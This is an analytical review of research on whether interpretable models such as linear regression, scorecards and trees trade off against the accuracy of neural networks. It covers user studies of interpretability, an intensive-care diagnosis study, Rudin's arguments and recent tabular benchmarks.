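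Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated how much harder a formula gets with each extra term or nonlinear function. In an online survey, 334 people answered eight multiple-choice questions each about randomly generated formulas, such as which number was closest to the output. Virgolin and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into a percentage and fitted it as follows:

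score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, o is the number of operations, f is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines, and c is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Adding a weighted feature to a linear model adds four symbols, two of which are operations, so it lowers the score by 1.8 points. Adding a sine lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine goes directly inside another such function.

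This fits the result of Slack and colleagues, because a network applies a nonlinear function in every hidden unit. However, their hidden units only took the larger of 0 and a number, which is much easier than taking a sine. The survey's formulas were also short, so its scores can't be extrapolated to models with hundreds of terms. Extrapolating them would give a linear model a score of zero at about 45 features.

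### Noticing when the model is wrong

People want interpretable models partly so they can tell when a model has made a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment had the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

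People who understood the model may have anchored on the price it predicted. They had just guessed what that price would be, and a good guess would also have been too high. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before seeing the model, and seeing the weights made no significant difference. In the fourth, participants didn't guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

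In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these people, the difference nearly vanished. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the weights had overloaded people with information, which made them overlook the unusual layout. Participants saw only two weights in this experiment, so "distracted" may be a better word than "overloaded."

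Seeing the weights helped experts who examined the model in advance to find errors, though it hindered laypeople who were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew from the weights that their model would misprice an apartment with three bathrooms, and they point out that a black box would have been harder to debug.

Seeing the weights didn't improve decisions on ordinary apartments either. People followed the 2-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the 8-feature model with hidden weights, although they would have done better to copy the model's predictions.

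In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Participants saw bar charts scoring each feature's importance. The scores were the weights of a ridge regression (a linear model that penalizes large weights), SHAP values or random numbers. On data with 19 numeric features, people were right 55% of the time with ridge regression, 53% with SHAP and 50% with random bars. With eight more features, most of them categorical, the figures were 47%, 70% and 60%.

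Random bars contain no information about the models, so the 60% result with random bars suggests that people were using something else on the screen. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many chose the model with the lower displayed error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for ranking the explanations, and it doesn't support the assumption that a simple model's weights help novices judge its quality. The number of features on the chart, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect.

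### Professionals and models of similar accuracy

Lipton's trade-off over features concerns linear models that match more flexible ones in accuracy. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues came closest to this comparison in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), but they used random forests, which combine many decision trees, instead of deep networks. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Their models predicted which students would fail and which houses would sell for at least $645,000. On the student data, linear regression and the forest both classified 87% of cases correctly, and a single tree classified 82%. On the housing data, linear regression classified 87% correctly, the forest 89% and the tree 86%.

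Participants saw one student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. All received a list of the most important features overall. Some also received the linear formula, the tree diagram or a SHAP chart for the forest, while others received no further explanation of the forest. On average, participants predicted the classifications of the linear regression and the tree no better than those of the forest, and they rated the two simple models as more confusing.

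In a second task, people had to name the model's most important feature. They did well with linear regression and with the forest's SHAP chart, and worst with the tree. Many picked the feature at the top of the tree diagram or one at the bottom, although the instructions had told them which features mattered most.

Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be as explainable to their users as interpretable ones. But a teacher who knows which students tend to fail can often predict an accurate model's answer without understanding the model. Bell and colleagues wanted participants to use their expertise, and removed zip codes from the housing data partly because outsiders wouldn't recognize them. Such knowledge may be why people did so well on the student data when they were shown only the forest, which gave them the least to read. Slack and colleagues avoided the problem by using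 features without meaning, but this made the task less realistic.

A proper test of Lipton's trade-off would give some people a linear model on heavily engineered features and others an equally accurate network on raw data. Bell and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Slack or Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, all three types of model could reach 100% accuracy, but only because the data were simple enough for logistic regression to do so without engineered features.

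### Bars, curves and heat maps

People's answers also depend on how researchers draw a model. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared a sparse linear model, drawn as a bar chart, with an additive model and a hybrid of the two. The additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a feature's effect can rise and then fall. All three models predicted house prices. Participants first had to pass a chart-reading test. Most of the 1,858 people who tried it failed, and 398 of those who passed took part.

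People read the linear model faster than the full additive model and remembered it better. But when asked how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another, they answered least accurately for the linear model, even with the chart in front of them. This is surprising, because the answer for a linear model is just the weight times the change. With the linear model's bar chart, though, people had to multiply, whereas with a curve they could read off two values and subtract. Some also found negative weights confusing. A linear model may therefore need a better display before people can benefit from its simple formula.

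When features interact, curves are less helpful because no single curve can describe a feature's effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested two ways of showing such interactions in models of bike rentals. One model drew several curves for the hour of the day, such as one for working days and another for days off. The other drew a single curve plus heat maps, whose colours showed the joint effect of the hour and another feature.

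The 25 participants answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. The experiment was small, and the order in which people saw the models was not balanced, so practice may have affected the result. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the difficulty with heat maps, because the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% right with the curves and 31% with the heat maps. Researchers usually class both models as interpretable.

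## Accuracy and features on real data

Lipton's point about obscure features depends on the claim that linear models need heavily engineered features to predict as well as deep networks. He cites one study for this claim, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), which used the records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive-care unit in Los Angeles to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had.

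### Predicting 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements

Hospital staff had recorded 13 variables, such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output, at irregular times. Lipton and colleagues averaged the readings within each hour and compared three types of model: logistic regression, a plain network with three hidden layers of 500 units, and a recurrent network. The recurrent network processes the hours in order and carries its hidden values from each hour to the next.

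Logistic regression and the plain network need a fixed number of inputs, but stays differ in length. The raw version therefore used three 12-hour stretches, from the beginning, middle and end of the stay. Each hour had a reading for each of 13 variables and a marker for each reading (1 if it is missing, 0 if not), for a total of 936 inputs. The engineered version used 12 summaries of each variable, such as its maximum and its slope, and 8 summaries of when staff had measured it. Lipton and colleagues computed all 20 over the whole stay and over three parts of it, which makes 1,040 features.

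They scored the models by micro AUC. This measure pools all pairs of a patient and a diagnosis, and gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct pair above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A baseline that knows only how common each diagnosis is already gets 0.7128. The best scores were:

| Model | Raw inputs | Engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8242 | 0.8472 |
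| Plain network | 0.8419 | 0.8669 |
| Recurrent network | 0.8730 | Not tested |

Engineered features closed about 47% of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network, and between 34% and 71% on the study's four other measures of accuracy. The linear model never matched the best network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to logistic regression on raw inputs, which received at most 36 hours of data from each stay, while the recurrent network received all of it. Some of the gain from engineered features may come from summaries that covered the whole stay.

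In these results, logistic regression on engineered features and the plain network on raw inputs come closest to a matched-accuracy comparison. Logistic regression did slightly better on four of the five measures. It needs 1,040 multiplications to score one diagnosis, while the network needs 968,500. A person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need about three hours for the logistic regression and 112 days for the network. Few people would call either model simulatable, but the linear model is far closer, so Lipton's case for the network has to depend on the features alone.

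### What a model can do with a missing reading

Lipton and colleagues give a neat mathematical reason why raw inputs suit recurrent networks better. Suppose xᵢ is a reading, set to 0 when it is missing, and mᵢ is its marker. A linear model computes

z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢmᵢ

where wᵢ and θᵢ are the weights of the reading and the marker. When the reading is missing, the two together contribute θᵢ, exactly as if staff had measured a value of θᵢ/wᵢ. If heart rate has a weight of 0.02 per beat and its marker has a weight of 1.8, the model treats every patient without a reading as if their heart rate were 90.

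A recurrent network can use the same missing-value marker differently for different patients. One child's heart rate may be missing because the child went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency. Earlier readings may help the network tell the two apart. A linear model can do this only if someone builds the context into a feature.

However, this explains little of the network's lead. Without markers, the best recurrent network scored 0.8662 and the best logistic regression on raw inputs scored 0.8201, a gap of 0.0461. With markers, the gap was 0.0488. Most of the difference must come from how the models used the measurements themselves.

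### Were the engineered features obscure?

Lipton and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their study can't show that feature engineering made the linear model less interpretable. They ask whether complex features might undermine the chief advantage of linear models, but don't answer the question.

Their own features are not very obscure. They made the ones for missing data as simple and intuitive as they could, and a doctor would easily understand a patient's highest heart rate in the first 12 hours. The hardest to understand is probably the standard deviation of the missing-data markers, which is largest when exactly half of the readings are missing. Engineering increased the number of inputs by only 11%, from 936 in the raw model. It's also not obvious that a weight on the heart rate in one hour is more informative than a weight on the heart rate's slope.

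The better complaint is that the features overlap. For each variable, the model receives the first reading, the last reading and the difference between them. Adding 1 to the weights of the first reading and the difference, and subtracting 1 from the weight of the last reading, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the three weights may mislead a doctor who reads them separately. Raw hourly readings have a milder version of this problem, since a patient's heart rate at noon is usually close to the rate at eleven.

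So the study gives fair support to the premise that linear models benefit from engineered features, but only weak support to the conclusion that those features make the models hard to understand.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), though she does not mention Lipton. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when data are structured and the features are meaningful, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks and large ensembles of trees.

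Rudin adds the condition "after preprocessing," which brings her position closer to Lipton's. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models and then correcting and reprocessing the data helped much more than changing the algorithm, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models whose features the team had constructed in the process. Rudin therefore agrees with Lipton that people have to work on the features, but she disagrees that the result must be obscure, because in her account people build features to make sense of the data.

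Rudin's best-known example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it might appear. COMPAS is a commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three rules is equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The result is impressive for short rules, but COMPAS is not a neural network or any other product of machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

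Scoring systems are a better test because they are linear models with whole-number weights, so a person can add up the points. Zhu, Tian and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote an algorithm that builds scoring systems for intensive care (*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, 2023). One of them uses 15 variables to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Patients over 80 get 13 points for age, those between 60 and 74 get 7, and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 50 points means a risk of about 13%, and 67 points means 50%. Zhu and colleagues report that their scoring systems are as accurate as black-box models and orders of magnitude smaller.

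These scorecards are linear models on engineered features. The algorithm turns age into yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is between 60 and 74, and reduces a day of heart rates to the highest one. Neither step makes the model harder to read. If anything, "7 points for being between 60 and 74" is easier to use than a weight per year of age, and scoring age ranges separately lets the predicted risk rise faster at some ages than at others. Feature engineering can therefore make a linear model more accurate without making it less decomposable, a possibility Lipton's trade-off leaves out.

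The scorecards don't refute Lipton's example, though. Zhu and colleagues predicted one outcome, not the 128 in his example, and the black-box models they compared the scorecards with were random forests and boosted trees, not deep networks. Nobody has shown that a 15-variable scorecard could match the recurrent network in predicting the children's diagnoses.

### Noise and the number of good models

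Many different models often predict a data set about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) also argues that if the set of accurate models is large, it probably contains a simple one.

Noise makes this set larger. Suppose outcomes are so unpredictable that even the best model is right only 70% of the time. On 1,000 test cases, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a simpler model with 69% accuracy will look much the same. If the best model is right 99.9% of the time, the standard error is 0.1 points, and a model that is one point worse is easy to distinguish. Noise also makes complicated models less accurate on new cases, because they fit accidents in the training data, so modellers tend to choose simpler ones. Rudin adds the condition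 that the simple models must be flexible enough to approximate the complicated ones.

She contrasts noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness, with problems like recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the input determines the right answer. Networks dominate the second group. For the first, she cites Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. In a 2001 reply to Breiman, Hoadley reported that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data.

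The argument gives a reason to try simple models but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Diagnosing children from 13 measurements is surely a noisy problem, yet the plain network beat logistic regression by 0.02 even when both had the same engineered features. Rudin could reply that Lipton and colleagues tried only one simple model, and a very restrictive one. In a 2021 survey also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five colleagues count time series, medical records and images as "raw" data, and say that networks currently have an advantage on such data. Lipton's evidence comes from raw data and most of Rudin's from tables of meaningful features, so they can both be right about their own examples. But raw data can be turned into such a table, as Zhu and colleagues did with intensive-care records.

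Rudin also concedes that many noisy problems need slightly more complexity than a linear model allows, although linear models were about the best available for the electrical grid. A plain linear model must add the same amount to the score for every year of age, and she knows of no model in health care or criminal justice for which that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off. She mainly defends additive models, which can fit such a curve, along with scorecards and carefully optimized trees. Her argument is therefore a good reason to prefer simple models to networks for many tabular datasets, but a much weaker reason to prefer plain linear regression.

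### Recent comparisons on tables of data

The largest recent benchmark supports this concession. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. On the 137 regression problems, where the outcome is a number, explainable boosting machines came first. These are additive models whose curves are built from many small trees, sometimes with a few interactions between pairs of features. Ordinary linear regression and the lasso were near the bottom. The two did not differ significantly, so making the linear model sparse reduced its accuracy only slightly.

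Adding engineered features, in this case polynomial terms, moved the lasso up into the second group, which directly supports a simple form of Lipton's premise. But the expanded model lost part of its advantage when Billa and colleagues tested the models on a range of outcomes left out of training, while the lasso on the original features held up better. Engineered terms can therefore make a linear model less reliable on new kinds of cases, in addition to making it longer.

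On the 79 classification problems, by contrast, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of the models, except that explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. Logistic regression often did as well as more flexible interpretable models. Lipton's examples are mostly classification problems, such as diagnosing diabetes, so his premise may hold less often there than in regression.

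Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with each other, so their results can't show how often linear models match deep networks. They mention a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which concentrated on additive models and found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On tabular data, deep networks may not be the most accurate alternative to linear models. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) note in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* that tree ensembles often outperform deep learning on such data.

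Liu and colleagues also show how much less accurate a readable tree can be than a large ensemble. They predicted household income from a 2022 American survey with about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A single tree with four leaves, which tested variables such as the education of the respondent's spouse, explained 28% of the variance in income on new data (R² = 0.28). An ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55%. Each tree in the ensemble has up to 64 leaves, so describing it in full takes up to 32,000 rules.

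They then searched the ensemble for a small set of rules that would predict nearly as well. Ten rules, few enough to read in a minute, reached an R² of 0.50, which recovers about 80% of the accuracy that the single tree had lost. The single tree was unusually small, so a somewhat larger one might have done better than 0.28.

The ten-rule model is also effectively a linear model on engineered features. Each rule is a feature that is 1 for people who meet its conditions and 0 for everyone else, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A computer found the features, but people can read them. The weights still need careful interpretation, because two rules from different trees can apply to the same person.

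Rudin blames the poor accuracy of ordinary trees partly on algorithms that choose one split at a time without checking whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. Billa and colleagues compared such trees with optimized ones on their classification problems. The optimized trees were considerably smaller but slightly less accurate, and took roughly 100 times as long to train. Better optimization may therefore improve a tree's readability more than its accuracy, at least when all the trees are shallow.

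### Pixels and the inside of networks

Lipton's trade-off depends on raw inputs meaning something to people, as a blood pressure reading does. A single pixel means little, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the same point about single words and fragments of sound. A linear model that classified photographs from a handful of pixels would be sparse, but nobody would learn much from its weights. On images, then, a network gains little decomposability by keeping the raw inputs, and its advantage over linear models is accuracy.

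Even the "raw" heart rates and blood pressures in the intensive-care study were processed. They were hourly averages, corrected for age and sex and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the version of the data on which the recurrent network did best, missing readings were also set to 0. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the network learned to recognize these zeros as missing values even without markers to flag them. Missing values are informative in themselves, since a recurrent network given only the markers scored 0.8409, more than any logistic regression on raw inputs. A doctor who took such a network's inputs at face value could think that it relied on a child's blood pressure when it relied on the staff's decision not to measure it.

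Some researchers try to build deep networks that use features people can interpret. Rudin describes networks for recognizing birds that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Like a linear model, the network reaches its answer with a weighted sum, in this case of similarities between parts that a birdwatcher can look at. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. However, the similarities themselves are still computed by the layers of a deep network.

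Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, doubt that people can label a network's learned features without a good deal of subjective judgment. They instead let the user choose the features and have the network compute a new set of weights for each case. If z is the list of chosen features, the prediction is a constant plus the sum of πᵢ(x)zᵢ, where the network calculates each πᵢ from the whole input x. Changing one input can change all the weights, so a weight does not show how much the prediction would change if its feature changed, as it would in a linear model.

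The formula alone also does not make the weights meaningful. In tests on artificial images of shapes, one version classified the images accurately, but its weights identified the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Versions with a more suitable design for the layers that produce the weights did much better. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their method moves the black box from the features to the weights. The method therefore supplies part of the decomposability that networks lacked. A person can see how much each feature added to a single prediction, but not why the network gave the feature that weight.
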